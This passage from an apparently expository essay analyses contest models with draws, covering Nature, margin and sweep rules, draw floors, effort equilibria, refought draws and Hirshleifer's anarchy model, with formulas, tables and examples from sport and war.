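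$$\text{Nature: } \frac{p_1}{p_2} = R \qquad \text{Margin: } \frac{p_1}{p_2} = \frac{R/(R+c)}{1/(1+cR)} = \frac{R(1+cR)}{R+c} \qquad \text{Sweep: } \frac{p_1}{p_2} = R^k$$

| Strength ratio R | Odds, Nature rule or no draws | Odds, margin rule | Odds, sweep rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 7.4 | 16 |
| 10 | 10 | 23.8 | 100 |
| 100 | 100 | 292 | 10,000 |

The Nature rule turns the same proportion of each side's wins into draws, which is 29% at $R = 4$.

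Under the margin rule, a win in the original contest becomes a draw if it was too narrow. This affects a larger share of the weaker side's wins, which tend to be narrower. At $R = 4$, 62% of the weaker side's wins fall short of the required margin, compared with 29% of the stronger side's.

Under the sweep rule, a side that has won one task still has to win the other. The stronger side does so 80% of the time and the weaker side only 20%, so the weaker side can fairly easily win one task by luck but rarely wins both.

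With two tasks, the two sides lose the same number of wins, even though the weaker side loses a much larger proportion of its own. The stronger side's chance falls from 80% to 64% and the weaker side's from 20% to 4%, so each loses 16 points. The gap between them stays at 60 points. This happens at every strength ratio, because $s_1 + s_2 = 1$ and therefore

$$s_1^2 - s_2^2 = (s_1 - s_2)(s_1 + s_2) = s_1 - s_2$$

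If the winner takes something from the loser, the value of an advantage depends on the gap between the two sides' chances of winning. In *A Noncooperative Model of Contest Network Formation* (2019), for example, rivals fight in pairs, the winner takes 1 from the loser, and nothing changes hands after a draw. Before subtracting the cost of effort, the stronger side's expected gain is $p_1 - p_2$. At $R = 4$ this is 0.60 without draws, 0.43 under the Nature rule and 0.49 under the margin rule. Under the sweep rule with two tasks it is still 0.60, so draws make outright victory less likely without reducing the average value of the advantage. A stronger side that dislikes risk would prefer to allow these draws, since it would gain the same on average and lose outright less often. This result is special to $k = 2$, and with three tasks the expected gain falls to 0.50.

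The odds can also mislead anyone who estimates strength from past results. Suppose a historian studies many wars between sides with a true strength ratio of 4, excludes the stalemates, and fits Tullock's formula to the rest. If the sweep rule describes these wars, the stronger side won 16 times as many as the weaker side. The historian concludes that $R = 16$ and predicts that the stronger side has a 94% chance of winning the next war, when the true chance is 64%. If the Nature rule describes them, the historian gets the strength ratio right but still predicts 80% instead of 57%.

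### Why draws disappear when one side is strong enough

Under all three rules, the chance of a draw shrinks towards zero as $R$ grows:

$$\text{Nature: } p_d = \frac{2}{R+3} \qquad \text{Margin: } p_d = \frac{8R}{(R+3)(1+3R)} \qquad \text{Sweep: } p_d = \frac{2R}{(R+1)^2}$$

For a large advantage, these are roughly $2/R$, $2.7/R$ and $2/R$. A thousandfold advantage leaves a draw probability of 0.2% or 0.3%.

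In these models, a sufficiently large advantage always breaks a stalemate, but this is an assumption rather than a finding. Vesperoni and Yıldızparlak require that a contestant who controls the whole disputed resource wins for certain, and in their formula a side's share of the resource approaches 100% as its advantage grows. Goel and Goyal assume directly that as the ratio of efforts grows without limit, the stronger side becomes certain to get the prize under any tie-breaking rule. One of those rules gives every tie to the weaker side, so the stronger side must become certain to win outright. The assumption is convenient for studying how hard people try in sports, but it rules out in advance that a weaker side could hold out against an opponent of any strength.

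The assumption is harder to spot in the Nature rule. Yu proves that the rule's general version, in which $f_1$ can be any increasing function, doesn't need relative homogeneity. Without that condition, $f_1$ may level off. If it levels off at 2 and the weaker side's strength is 0.5, the stronger side can never be more than four times as strong, and it would win less than 57% of the time even with an unlimited budget. This might happen to an army that has to attack through a narrow pass, where only so many soldiers can fight at once.

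Relative homogeneity rules this out, because it forces $f_1$ to be a power function, which has no upper bound. The condition directly restricts only how the odds between contestants respond when everyone scales up their effort, but together with the rule's other conditions it implies that enough effort always wins.

The margin and sweep rules also rely on $c$ and $k$ staying fixed as $R$ grows, which may not happen if the stronger side's task expands with its advantage. A losing army may scatter into the countryside, forcing its opponent to win in more places, or a powerful state may demand a whole territory when a weaker one would have settled for a border province. Suppose the number of tasks $k$ rises in step with $R$. A side with a tenfold advantage then has to win ten tasks, and its chance of winning them all is $(10/11)^{10}$, or 39%. With a hundredfold advantage and a hundred tasks,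 the chance is 37%, and it never falls below $1/e$, or about 36.8%. The weaker side has practically no chance of winning, but most rounds still end in a draw.

### A draw that strength can't prevent

The simplest way to drop the assumption that enough strength always wins is to add a draw floor, φ, which is a probability of a draw that no advantage can remove. None of the three rules above has one when used with power functions, so we add it by hand as an illustration. With probability φ the round ends in a draw whatever the contestants do, and otherwise the original rule applies:

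$$p_i^{\text{floor}} = (1 - \varphi)\,p_i, \qquad p_d^{\text{floor}} = \varphi + (1-\varphi)\,p_d$$

With φ = 0.3, an invented value, the stronger side's chance of winning can never exceed 0.70.

| Strength ratio R | Stronger side wins, no draws except the floor | With the Nature or margin rule as well | With the sweep rule as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
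| 100 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| No limit | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

A floor makes sense when the cause of the draw is outside the contestants' control. In a five-day cricket match, rain can take away so much playing time that even a far better team can't win. Vesperoni and Yıldızparlak mention lobbying contests that nobody wins because the authority breaks its promise to award the prize. *An Application of Contest Success Functions for Draws on European Soccer* adds a promotion contest in which the employer can legally reject every candidate.

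It is easy to mistake a chance of a draw that contestants can lower for a floor, as the last example shows. If the employer rejects everyone because the budget has been cut, no candidate can change that, and φ is the chance of a cut. But *An Application of Contest Success Functions for Draws on European Soccer* describes an employer who rejects everyone for lack of a suitable candidate, which a good enough candidate could prevent.

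In war, a comparable floor might come from outside powers that impose a ceasefire, or from a weapon that makes the final step of conquest too dangerous. But a strong enough attacker may be able to ignore the outside powers or destroy the weapon first. To justify a floor, one has to argue that extra capability doesn't help against the particular obstacle. Showing that stalemates are common isn't enough, because ordinary draws under the three rules are common too.

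Data from moderately unequal contests may not show whether the chance of a draw has a floor. At $R = 4$, in a contest with a floor of 0.3 and no other draws, the stronger side wins with probability 0.56, the weaker side wins with probability 0.14, and they draw with probability 0.30. Under the Nature rule, which has no floor, the probabilities are 0.57, 0.14 and 0.29. Researchers would need thousands of observations to tell these apart. At $R = 100$, however, the stronger side wins 69% of the time with the floor and 97% of the time under the Nature rule. Researchers could do better by comparing contests at several strength ratios, because at parity 30% of contests end in a draw with the floor and 50% do under the Nature rule. But they would still be guessing about advantages larger than any they had observed. A floor also applies to only one round, so whether it protects the weaker side for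 long depends on whether the sides fight again.

### Being stronger than the opponent and being strong enough to win

So far $R$ has measured relative capability, which is how strong one side is compared with the other. Some contests also require absolute capability, because winning is hard even without an opponent. A mountaineer who is ten times as good as any rival may still fail to reach the summit.

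The Nature rule can represent this with a larger $z$. Suppose we raise $z$ from 1 to 10 and leave the weaker side's strength at 0.5.

| Strength ratio R | Stronger side wins, z = 1 | Stronger side wins, z = 10 | Draw, z = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.17 |

With $z = 10$, a tenfold advantage gives the stronger side only a 32% chance of victory. The weaker side wins just 3% of the time, and the rest of the rounds are draws because the task itself is hard. Unlike a draw floor, this difficulty can be overcome with enough strength, and a hundredfold advantage raises the chance of victory to 83%.

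How the stronger side got its advantage also matters. If $z = 1$ and one side reaches $R = 10$ by sabotage, cutting its opponent's strength from 0.5 to 0.05 while its own stays at 0.5, its chance of winning is $0.5/1.55$, or 32%. If it had instead grown ten times stronger, its chance would have been 77%. Even disarming the opponent completely would give it only a one-in-three chance of winning. Under the margin and sweep rules, only the ratio of strengths counts, so sabotage and growth work equally well.

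*An Application of Contest Success Functions for Draws on European Soccer* reports that Blavatskyy defends the Nature rule's dependence on total effort by arguing that draws should be rare when both contestants try hard. The paper also notes a practical drawback: the rule depends on the units of effort. If a modeller switches from dollars to cents and leaves $z$ unchanged, every effort becomes a hundred times larger and the draws almost disappear. The modeller has to rescale $z$ as well, which requires some idea of what $z$ stands for in the real contest. Knowing that one side is ten times as strong as the other is therefore not enough to predict how often it wins.

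### How quickly strength overcomes a hard task

Another way to model absolute capability is to set a standard that the winner has to meet. *Tournaments with a Standard* (Drugov, Ryvkin and Zhang, 2024) gives several real examples, including the Netflix Prize, launched in 2006 for the best algorithm for predicting how users would rate films. The winning algorithm had to be at least 10% more accurate than the one Netflix already had, so a contestant could beat all the others and still not win the prize.

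To add a standard to Tullock's raffle with $r = 1$, we keep the distribution of luck that produces Tullock's formula. The performance of a side that spends $x_i$ then falls short of a standard $\rho$ with probability $e^{-x_i/\rho}$. Luck is independent, so both sides fall short with probability $e^{-(x_1+x_2)/\rho}$. If at least one meets the standard, the better performance wins with Tullock's usual odds. Drugov and colleagues therefore obtain

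$$p_1 = \frac{x_1}{x_1+x_2}\left[1 - e^{-(x_1+x_2)/\rho}\right]$$

As under the Nature rule, the odds among decided rounds are $R$ and the chance of a draw depends on total effort. But draws disappear much faster. We can choose $\rho$ so that evenly matched sides again draw half the time, and hold the weaker side's effort fixed.

| Strength ratio R | Draws, Nature rule (z = 1) | Draws, fixed standard |
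|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 40% | 35% |
| 4 | 29% | 18% |
| 10 | 15% | 2% |

Fullerton and McAfee's model of an innovation contest, which Drugov and colleagues extend, shows why. Effort in this model is the number of ideas a contestant tries, and each idea is picked independently at random from the same pool. If 90% of ideas fall short of the standard, each extra try multiplies the chance that all of them fail by 0.9, so ten tries all fail 35% of the time and a hundred tries all fail about 0.003% of the time.

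A large advantage is worth less under the Nature rule because the obstacle itself is uncertain. In the version of the patent race that can end in a real draw, the market closes at a random time, which is sometimes so early that even a very strong side has had no time to act. If the deadline is fixed instead, the chance that neither side succeeds in time falls exponentially with their total effort, as in the formula with a standard. For an invasion, a fixed deadline might describe a campaign that has to finish before winter, and a random deadline might describe one that has to finish before a foreign power decides to intervene.

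When the task is difficult, the choice between the Nature rule and a fixed standard greatly changes the predicted value of an overwhelming advantage. If evenly matched sides draw 91% of the time, as they do under the Nature rule with $z = 10$, a hundredfold advantage gives the stronger side an 83% chance of victory under that rule and 98% with a fixed standard.

But if no idea in the pool is good enough, every try fails, however many there are. This is one of the better arguments for a draw floor. Suppose a drug company thinks there is a 30% chance that no compound can cure a disease. No research budget can raise its chance of finding a cure above 70%. Here φ is the probability that the task is impossible, or 30%.

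A run of failures doesn't show whether a task is impossible or only hard. In 2004 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a race for driverless cars over a 142-mile desert course. Drugov and colleagues report that the best vehicle, from Carnegie Mellon University, completed 7.32 miles. Nobody won the prize. The size of Carnegie Mellon's lead over its rivals would have been a poor guide to its chance of finishing. DARPA held a second race the following year on a course of similar length, and five vehicles finished.

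## Do contestants try harder when a draw is possible?

The comparisons so far held each side's effort fixed. In a real contest each side chooses its effort, and the chance of a draw may change that choice. Whether draws raise or lower effort depends on what causes them. Under the sweep rule, two evenly matched sides may try slightly harder than they would without draws. Under the Nature rule, they always try less hard, and they make no effort at all if draws are likely enough.

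### Spending at parity

Economists predict effort by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of outlays at which neither side could gain by changing its own while the other's stays the same. The table sets Tullock's formula with $r = 1$ beside two rules under which a draw pays nothing (δ = 0):

| Rule | Each side spends | Rounds drawn | Each side's expected net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No draws | 0.250 | 0% | 0.25 |
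| Sweep rule, k = 1.44 | 0.265 | 26% | 0.10 |
| Sweep rule, k = 2 | 0.250 | 50% | 0 |
| Nature rule, z = 0.1 | 0.243 | 17% | 0.17 |
| Nature rule, z = 0.5 | 0.155 | 62% | 0.04 |
| Nature rule, z = 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 |

### Why effort can rise when a draw pays nothing

Under the sweep rule, side 1 wins with probability $s_1^k$. As in Tullock's formula, an extra unit of effort raises $s_1$ by $r/(4x)$ when both sides spend $x$, and each unit of $s_1$ now raises the chance of winning by $k(1/2)^{k-1}$. Side 1 stops spending when the product of the two equals 1, so

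$$x = \frac{rk}{2^{k+1}}$$

Vesperoni and Yıldızparlak derive this formula and show that for $k$ up to 2 the equilibrium exists whatever the draw prize.

In the promotion contest, having two tasks leaves effort unchanged. Doing better on task A helps a candidate only if they also win task B, which happens half of the time. But effort improves the candidate's chances on both tasks, and two times a half is one. With three tasks, doing better on one helps only if the candidate wins the other two, which happens a quarter of the time. Three times a quarter is less than one, so effort falls.

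As $k$ goes from one task to two, each side's spending rises slightly and then falls back. It peaks at $k = 1/\ln 2$, or about 1.44, at 6% more than without draws. No whole number of independent tasks gives that value, so the increase is possible only under the other reading of the sweep rule, in which the sides compete for a resource such as ball possession. Vesperoni and Yıldızparlak note that estimates of $k$ for Europe's main football leagues are close to 1.44.

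They attribute the increase to stronger competition. Against a rival who is behind, extra effort both wins more rounds and makes a draw less likely. If the rival's effort is only 0.1, a side's best reply is 0.22 without draws, 0.25 with $k = 1.44$ and 0.28 with $k = 2$. When both sides reason this way, each raises its effort in response to the other and both end up with less, with an expected gain of zero at $k = 2$. An employer who demands success on two tasks gets the same effort as before but awards the promotion only half as often.

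With three tasks and no prize for a draw, this equilibrium breaks down. Each side would put in effort worth 0.19 of the prize for a one-in-eight chance of winning, and would do better to stay out. A draw must be worth more than a twelfth of the prize to keep both sides in. Vesperoni and Yıldızparlak find that introducing draws always lowers individual effort when there are three or more contestants.

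The increase for two contestants also depends on the exact form of the rule. Suppose the manager's mood decides both tasks together in half of all promotion contests, and the tasks are independent in the other half. Side 1 then wins with probability $\frac{1}{2}s_1 + \frac{1}{2}s_1^2$. Evenly matched candidates draw 25% of the time, almost the same as with $k = 1.44$, but each spends exactly 0.25, so a draw rate of about a quarter is not enough reason to expect more effort.

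### Why effort falls under the Nature rule

Under the Nature rule with $r = 1$ and no draw prize, each side spends

$$x = \frac{1 - 4z + \sqrt{1 + 8z}}{8}$$

Earlier, with each side's effort fixed at 0.25, $z = 1/2$ produced draws half the time. When the sides can adjust their effort, they cut it to 0.155, and draws rise to 62%.

The reason is how effort affects the chance of a draw. Suppose both sides spend 0.25, and side 1 adds another 0.01. Under the sweep rule with $k = 2$, its chance of winning rises by one percentage point, nearly all of it taken from the rival's chance of winning, while the chance of a draw hardly changes. Under the Nature rule with $z = 1/2$, the same spending adds only 0.7 points, two thirds of which comes from draws. Nature's $z$ is added to the total that each side's spending is divided by, so extra spending raises the chance of winning by less. Side 1 would gain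 less than the extra 0.01 it spends, so it cuts its effort.

Nature's tickets also make cutting back less dangerous, because a rival no longer wins for certain against an idle opponent. If $z = 1$ and the rival is idle, spending 0.01 gives a contestant slightly less than a 1% chance of the prize. Neither side has a reason to start spending, so every round ends in a draw.

The two rules agree on effort when they produce equally many draws. Let $p$ be each side's chance of winning in equilibrium. Under the Nature rule with $r = 1$, each side spends $p(1-p)$, so effort always falls as draws become more likely. The margin rule gives the same result, since Goel and Goyal find that each side spends $rc/(1+c)^2$ at parity.

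| Rounds drawn in equilibrium | Each side spends, Nature or margin rule | Each side spends, sweep rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 10% | 0.248 | 0.259 |
| 25% | 0.234 | 0.265 |
| 50% | 0.188 | 0.250 |

For rare draws the difference is small. At 50%, each side spends a third more under the sweep rule than under the other two.

### What the draw prize does to effort

One might expect a bigger draw prize to make both sides relax, but at parity this depends on the rule again.

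| Draw prize δ | Sweep rule (k = 2) | Margin rule (c = 3) | Nature rule (z = 0.1) | Nature rule (z = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.188 | 0.243 | 0.155 |
| 1/3 | 0.250 | 0.188 | 0.216 | 0.066 |
| 1/2 | 0.250 | 0.188 | 0.200 | 0 |

Under the sweep and margin rules, a draw is most likely when both sides make the same effort. The chance of a draw levels off at this peak, so a small change in one side's effort barely affects it. A side deciding whether to try a little harder can therefore ignore the value of a draw. Vesperoni and Yıldızparlak expect the same in any model where evenly matched sides draw equally often at every level of effort.

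The Nature rule doesn't meet that condition. Under this rule, effort makes draws less likely, so a higher draw prize discourages effort. With $z = 1/2$ and δ = 1/2, neither side exerts any effort, the round always ends in a draw, and each side receives half the prize. Both do better than in the contest without draws, where each wins half the time but also exerts effort.

The draw prize starts to matter under the sweep rule when one side's budget is smaller than the equilibrium effort. Suppose $k = 2$ and the poorer side has only 0.1 to spend. The richer side spends 0.216 if the draw prize is 1/2 and 0.237 if it is 1/3. Its lead makes draws less likely, so a larger draw prize gives it a reason to spend less. The poorer side would also like to narrow the gap, but it is already spending its whole budget. Total effort therefore falls as the draw prize rises.

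Vesperoni and Yıldızparlak suggest that this explains why football moved from two points for a win to three, a change that began to spread in the 1980s and cut δ from 1/2 to 1/3. Clubs differ greatly in the talent they can afford, so the model predicts more effort under the new rule. However, the model has only one kind of effort, so it can't predict whether a team would use it to attack or to defend.

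### When one side wants the prize more

Deng, Wang and Wu (2018), in *Incentives in lottery contests with draws*, studied contests between two contestants who value the prize differently. They found that allowing draws always lowers total effort, but raises the winner's expected effort if the two valuations are far enough apart.

The possibility of a draw can reduce total effort while raising the winner's expected effort, because it affects the two sides differently. Suppose the Nature rule applies and the prize is worth 4 to side 1 and 1 to side 2. Without draws, side 1's effort is 0.64 and side 2's is 0.16. With $z = 0.1$, side 1's effort rises to 0.69 and side 2's falls to 0.10. Total effort falls slightly, from 0.80 to 0.79, while the winner's expected effort, counted as zero if there is a draw, rises from 0.544 to 0.549.

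Side 1 faced weak opposition, and Nature's tickets strengthen it enough to make spending more worthwhile. Side 2 was already badly outspent, so the added opposition leads it to spend less. In a raffle, a side's best reply grows with the opposition it faces until that opposition reaches a quarter of what the prize is worth to the side, and shrinks after that. Two equal sides are exactly at that peak when draws are impossible, so adding Nature's tickets pushes them past it and both spend less.

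### Giving ties to the weaker side

Some contests need a winner even after a tie. Goel and Goyal ask who should get the prize in a tie if the organiser wants as much effort as possible. They prove that when the outcome depends on the ratio of efforts, both contestants try hardest if the weaker one wins every tie. The weaker contestant is the one who values the prize less or, equivalently, finds effort harder.

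With the margin rule at $c = 3$ and the same valuations of 4 and 1, the effect is large:

| Who gets the prize after a tie | Stronger side spends | Weaker side spends |
|---|---|---|
| Ties impossible (c = 1) | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Weaker side | 0.98 | 0.24 |
| Coin toss | 0.63 | 0.16 |
| Stronger side | 0.28 | 0.07 |

If ties go to the weaker side, the stronger side has to get far enough ahead to avoid a tie, and the weaker side gains from every step towards equality. If ties go to the stronger side, both have less incentive to try. The stronger side still wins if the weaker side draws level, and some of the weaker side's effort only turns outright losses into ties that it also loses.

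Goel and Goyal's theorem assumes that ties are more likely when efforts are closer and that each side has diminishing returns to effort. They verify both conditions for the margin rule with $r$ up to 1. For the sweep rule, they verify them only when $rk$ is at most 1, which excludes the calibration used here ($r = 1$, $k = 2$). Their condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the result may still hold there. They also prove a corresponding theorem for contests that depend on the difference between efforts.

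It fails under the Nature rule. With $r = 1$, promising one side the prize after a tie is equivalent to giving that side some free effort, and it reduces its own effort by the same amount. If $z = 0.1$ and the weaker side gets the prize after a tie, it cuts its effort from 0.16 to 0.06, while the stronger side stays at 0.64. If the stronger side gets the prize instead, it drops to 0.54 and the weaker side stays at 0.16. Total effort is 0.70 either way.

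Goel and Goyal find that, when $r = 1/2$, the timing of a tie-breaking coin toss can change how much two identical contestants spend. With $z = 1/2$, each spends 0.0625 if the coin is tossed after the contest. If the organiser tosses it beforehand and announces who will get any tie, the favoured side spends 0.028 and the other spends 0.111. Their total spending is 11% higher, although the early toss is just as fair. Under the sweep and margin rules, the tie-breaking rule makes no difference when the contestants are identical.

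An organiser who can favour the weaker side in other ways may not want draws. Goel and Goyal report earlier work, including a 2023 article by Li, Wu and Xing, in which an organiser who can freely weight the contestants' efforts gains nothing more by allowing draws.

### Effort when draws lead to another round

The fall in effort under the Nature rule depends on the draw being final. In *Repeated Contests with Draws*, Franke and Metzger (2023) let the contestants fight again after each draw. In the version with no limit on the number of rounds, where contestants choose their effort anew each round, two equal sides each spend $(1-z)/4$ per round.

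With $z = 1/2$, each side spends 0.125 per round, less than the 0.155 it would spend if a draw ended the contest, because a draw now leaves it another chance to win. But two thirds of the rounds end in a draw, so the contest lasts three rounds on average and each side expects to spend 0.375 in total. Together they expect to spend 0.75, compared with 0.50 in a contest without draws and 0.31 when a draw is final.

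Franke and Metzger also consider a contest with a fixed last round that must produce a winner. If the contestants choose their effort round by round, total effort exceeds the level without draws as long as $z$ is below 3/4. If they must commit to their effort for every round at the start, total effort equals that level. In that case they exert effort only in the first and last rounds, since first-round effort is sure to be used and the last round can't end in a draw.

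Refighting draws can lower effort when the contestants commit in advance and there is no last round. They are reluctant to commit effort to distant rounds that may never take place, so their planned effort falls towards zero in later rounds. With $z = 1/2$, the two sides' total effort is about 0.40. But with two contestants and a small enough $z$, even this version produces slightly more effort than a contest without draws.

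### Laboratory tests

Two experiments have tested how people respond to ties in all-pay auctions, where everyone pays their bid and the highest bidder wins. Luck doesn't affect who wins, because any lead, or any lead above a set margin, is decisive. The experiments therefore don't directly test the three rules above, which all leave room for luck.

*All-pay auctions with ties* (Gelder, Kovenock and Roberson, 2016) analyses a theoretical contest in which a bidder must beat the other by a required margin to win. The bidders in effect randomise between trying to win and trying only to tie. Expected bids do not consistently rise or fall as the margin or the value of a tie increases. *Behavior in All-Pay Auctions with Ties* (Gelder, Kovenock and Sheremeta, 2015) reports a similar pattern in the laboratory. When a tie paid each player half the prize, spending rose over some ranges of the margin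 and fell over others, and at certain margins it could exceed spending in the ordinary auction. Cutting the payment for a tie raised total spending at some margins and lowered it at others, as the theory predicted.

In *Designing contests between heterogeneous contestants*, Llorente-Saguer, Sheremeta and Szech (2022) tested giving ties to the weaker player. They recruited 240 participants at the University of Bonn and paired them for 40 rounds. The prize was worth 180 units to the stronger player and 60 to the weaker one. Three versions of the experiment capped bids at 53, so two players could tie by both bidding the maximum.

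| Stronger player's chance of winning a tie | Weaker player's average bid (predicted) | Stronger player's average bid (predicted) | Total (predicted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 17.5 (10.0) | 35.2 (30.0) | 52.8 (40.0) |
| 1/6 | 26.1 (47.0) | 25.7 (33.3) | 51.9 (80.3) |
| 0 | 31.2 (45.2) | 27.0 (23.4) | 58.2 (68.6) |

Favouring the weaker player encouraged that player to bid more, but far less than the theory predicted. The stronger player bid less, even in the version where in theory it should have bid more, and total bids didn't differ significantly between the three versions. With only six independent groups of players per version, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect on the total. Part of the shortfall came from stronger players who gave up and bid nothing, although almost any other bid would have earned them more on average.

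## When does a standoff last, and when does it break?

A draw protects the weaker side only if nobody resumes the fight. At a strength ratio of 4, under the sweep rule with two tasks, the weaker side avoids defeat in 36% of rounds, nearly always by drawing. If the sides refight every draw until somebody wins, the weaker side wins only 6% of the time. That is worse than its 20% chance under Tullock's formula, which allows no draws.

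### Refighting a draw

Suppose that after each draw the sides fight another round with probability $h$, at the same strengths as before, and otherwise stop for good. Let $P_1$ be the stronger side's chance of winning eventually. It can win this round, or it can draw, fight again and face the same prospects as at the start:

$$P_1 = p_1 + h\,p_d\,P_1, \qquad \text{so} \qquad P_1 = \frac{p_1}{1 - h\,p_d}$$

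The weaker side's chance has $p_2$ in place of $p_1$. The same reasoning gives the chance that the contest ends in a lasting standoff:

$$P_{\text{standoff}} = \frac{(1-h)\,p_d}{1 - h\,p_d}$$

For $R = 4$ and $k = 2$, the results are:

| Chance that the sides refight a draw (h) | Stronger side wins | Weaker side wins | Standoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.05 | 0.19 |
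| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0 |

As $h$ rises, more standoffs turn into wins, and each side's odds of winning them are the same as in any round that has a winner. Under the sweep rule those odds are 16 to 1, so the stronger side gets 16 of every 17 of these wins. If $h$ is above 0.625, the weaker side is more likely to lose than if draws were impossible.

The weaker side does better under the other rules. When the sides refight every draw, it wins 12% of the time under the margin rule and 20% under the Nature rule. The 20% matches Tullock's figure, so refighting draws under the Nature rule delays the result without changing the odds. A draw floor also just delays the result, provided each round is a fresh chance to get past it.

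These figures leave out the effort spent in extra rounds and assume that neither side changes its effort. The extra effort is modest in this example, because a contest with $R = 4$, $k = 2$ and every draw refought lasts 1.5 rounds on average.

Whether a draw counts as final also depends on how long one waits. An armistice with a 2% chance of collapsing each year has a 64% chance of collapsing within 50 years and an 87% chance within a century. A settlement that looks final to the people who sign it may therefore collapse in their grandchildren's lifetimes.

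### Growth between rounds

So far the sides have returned to each new round as strong as they left the last one. But a side may use the pause to recruit soldiers, build factories or, if it is an AI system, improve its capabilities. Suppose the sides start at parity and one of them doubles its strength relative to the other after every draw. With $k = 2$ and every draw refought, the contest goes as follows:

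| Round | R | Chance of reaching this round | Growing side wins in this round | Other side wins in this round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 2 | 2 | 50% | 22.2% | 5.6% |
| 3 | 4 | 22% | 14.2% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 8 | 7% | 5.6% | 0.1% |
| All later rounds | 16 or more | 1.4% | 1.4% | under 0.01% |

The growing side wins about 68% of the time and the other side about 32%, with 97% of the other side's wins coming in the first two rounds. The growing side's chance of eventually winning rises to 87% after one draw and 96% after two.

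The advantage from repeated doubling is limited because half of these contests end in the first round, before any growth. Growth matters more when draws are common. With three tasks instead of two, evenly matched sides draw three quarters of the time, and the growing side eventually wins 84% of contests. Changing the rule for draws matters less. With the same settings as before, the growing side wins 66% of contests under the margin rule and 62% under the Nature rule.

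None of this helps the growing side if the first draw is final, because its chance of winning then stays at 25%. It also gains nothing if its rival grows equally fast.

### Bad luck or a fixed obstacle

Both calculations treat luck in each round as independent of earlier rounds. A replay of a drawn football match may end differently because the ball will bounce differently. But if an impassable gorge separates two armies, an attack next month will fail for the same reason as one this month.

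A single round can't show which kind of draw has occurred. Suppose $R = 4$ and there is a 30% chance of an obstacle that stops both sides from winning. If there is no obstacle, the sweep rule applies with $k = 2$. The first round ends in a draw 52% of the time, whether luck decides afresh each round if there is an obstacle or decides once and for all at the beginning. If the sides then refight every draw, the results are very different:

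| | Stronger side eventually wins | Weaker side eventually wins | Standoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle appears afresh by chance each round | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Obstacle is there from the start or never | 0.66 | 0.04 | 0.30 |

Repeated draws are evidence of a fixed obstacle. In the second case, the chance of such an obstacle rises from 30% before the fighting to 57% after one draw, 81% after two and 93% after three. Each further draw therefore makes the stalemate less likely to break soon, although someone who assumed that luck decided each round independently would still expect it to.

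Many causes of stalemate in war last for more than one battle. Amos C. Fox argues in the *RUSI Journal* that terrain, the positions of forces and operational realities often force commanders to fight by attrition, whatever they would prefer. War on the Rocks describes Ukraine's failed counteroffensive in summer 2023, in which Ukrainian troops attacked fortified Russian defences that had no exposed flank. Another attack in the same place with the same equipment would have faced much the same problem.

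Most obstacles, however, are less permanent than a gorge. An army can move its forces, and engineers can clear a minefield or build a bridge. Growth may therefore break a stalemate that repeated attempts can't, but only if it gives the attacker the particular capability it lacks.

### When each round pays for the next

A standoff can also persist without draws if every round divides the prize. Hirshleifer (1995) modeled this situation in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, where each contestant divides its resources between production and fighting, and the fighting determines how much each holds. Hirshleifer meant the model to cover cases as different as international struggles over resources, gang warfare in Prohibition-era Chicago and animals defending their territories.

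A simplified version shows the main mechanism. Suppose side 1 holds $\rho$ times as many resources as side 2, and both spend the same fraction on fighting. Side 1 then fights with $\rho$ times the effort. If Tullock's formula gives each side's share of the resources, the ratio in the next round is

$$\rho_{\text{next}} = \rho^r$$

Starting from 4:1, three rounds of fighting produce these ratios:

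| Decisiveness exponent | Start | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 1.41 | 1.19 |
| r = 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| r = 1.5 | 4 | 8 | 22.6 | 108 |

With $r = 0.5$, a side that holds a fifth of the resources gets a third of them in the next round, so the weaker side catches up. With $r = 1.5$, it gets only a ninth, so it has less to fight with in the following round, and after three rounds it has less than 1% of the total. Hirshleifer concludes that anarchy, his name for this balance without a ruler, can last only if extra fighting effort has strongly diminishing returns.

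A side can also fight harder than its rival. If side 1 spends a fraction $f_1$ of its resources on fighting and side 2 spends $f_2$, the ratio comes to rest at

$$\rho^* = \left(\frac{f_1}{f_2}\right)^{r/(1-r)}$$

when $r$ is below 1. If side 1 devotes twice as large a fraction to fighting, it ends up with twice as many resources when $r = 0.5$, but 512 times as many when $r = 0.9$. A balance can therefore be stable and still leave one side with almost nothing.

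When $r$ is above 1, the weaker side can hold its position for a while by devoting a larger fraction of its resources to fighting. At a resource ratio of 4:1 with $r = 1.5$, its fraction must be 59% larger than its rival's. This balance is unstable, because if the ratio slips slightly above 4, it keeps rising unless the weaker side increases its fraction again. At 64:1, the weaker side would need four times its rival's fraction, so if the rival devoted a quarter of its resources to fighting, the weaker side would have to devote everything it has.

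Hirshleifer adds the condition that each side's income must stay above the minimum it needs to survive. Suppose there are 100 units of resources, each side spends half of what it holds on fighting, and each needs to produce 12 units to feed itself. A side with 20 units produces only 10, so it collapses at once, even if $r = 0.5$ and the next round would have raised its holding to 33. When anarchy breaks down, Hirshleifer expects either a formless condition he calls "amorphy" or a more organised system such as a hierarchy.

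The dividing line at $r = 1$ depends on treating each side as a single decision-maker. *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production* (Hausken, 2006) models groups with a collective action problem, in which each member would prefer to let the others fight. In that model, a balance between fighting and production can survive with $r$ above 1 and with strict income requirements. The balance becomes easier to upset as fighting becomes more decisive or more costly, or as the groups' fighting efficiencies diverge. So $r$ alone isn't enough to predict whether an armed balance between two countries will last.

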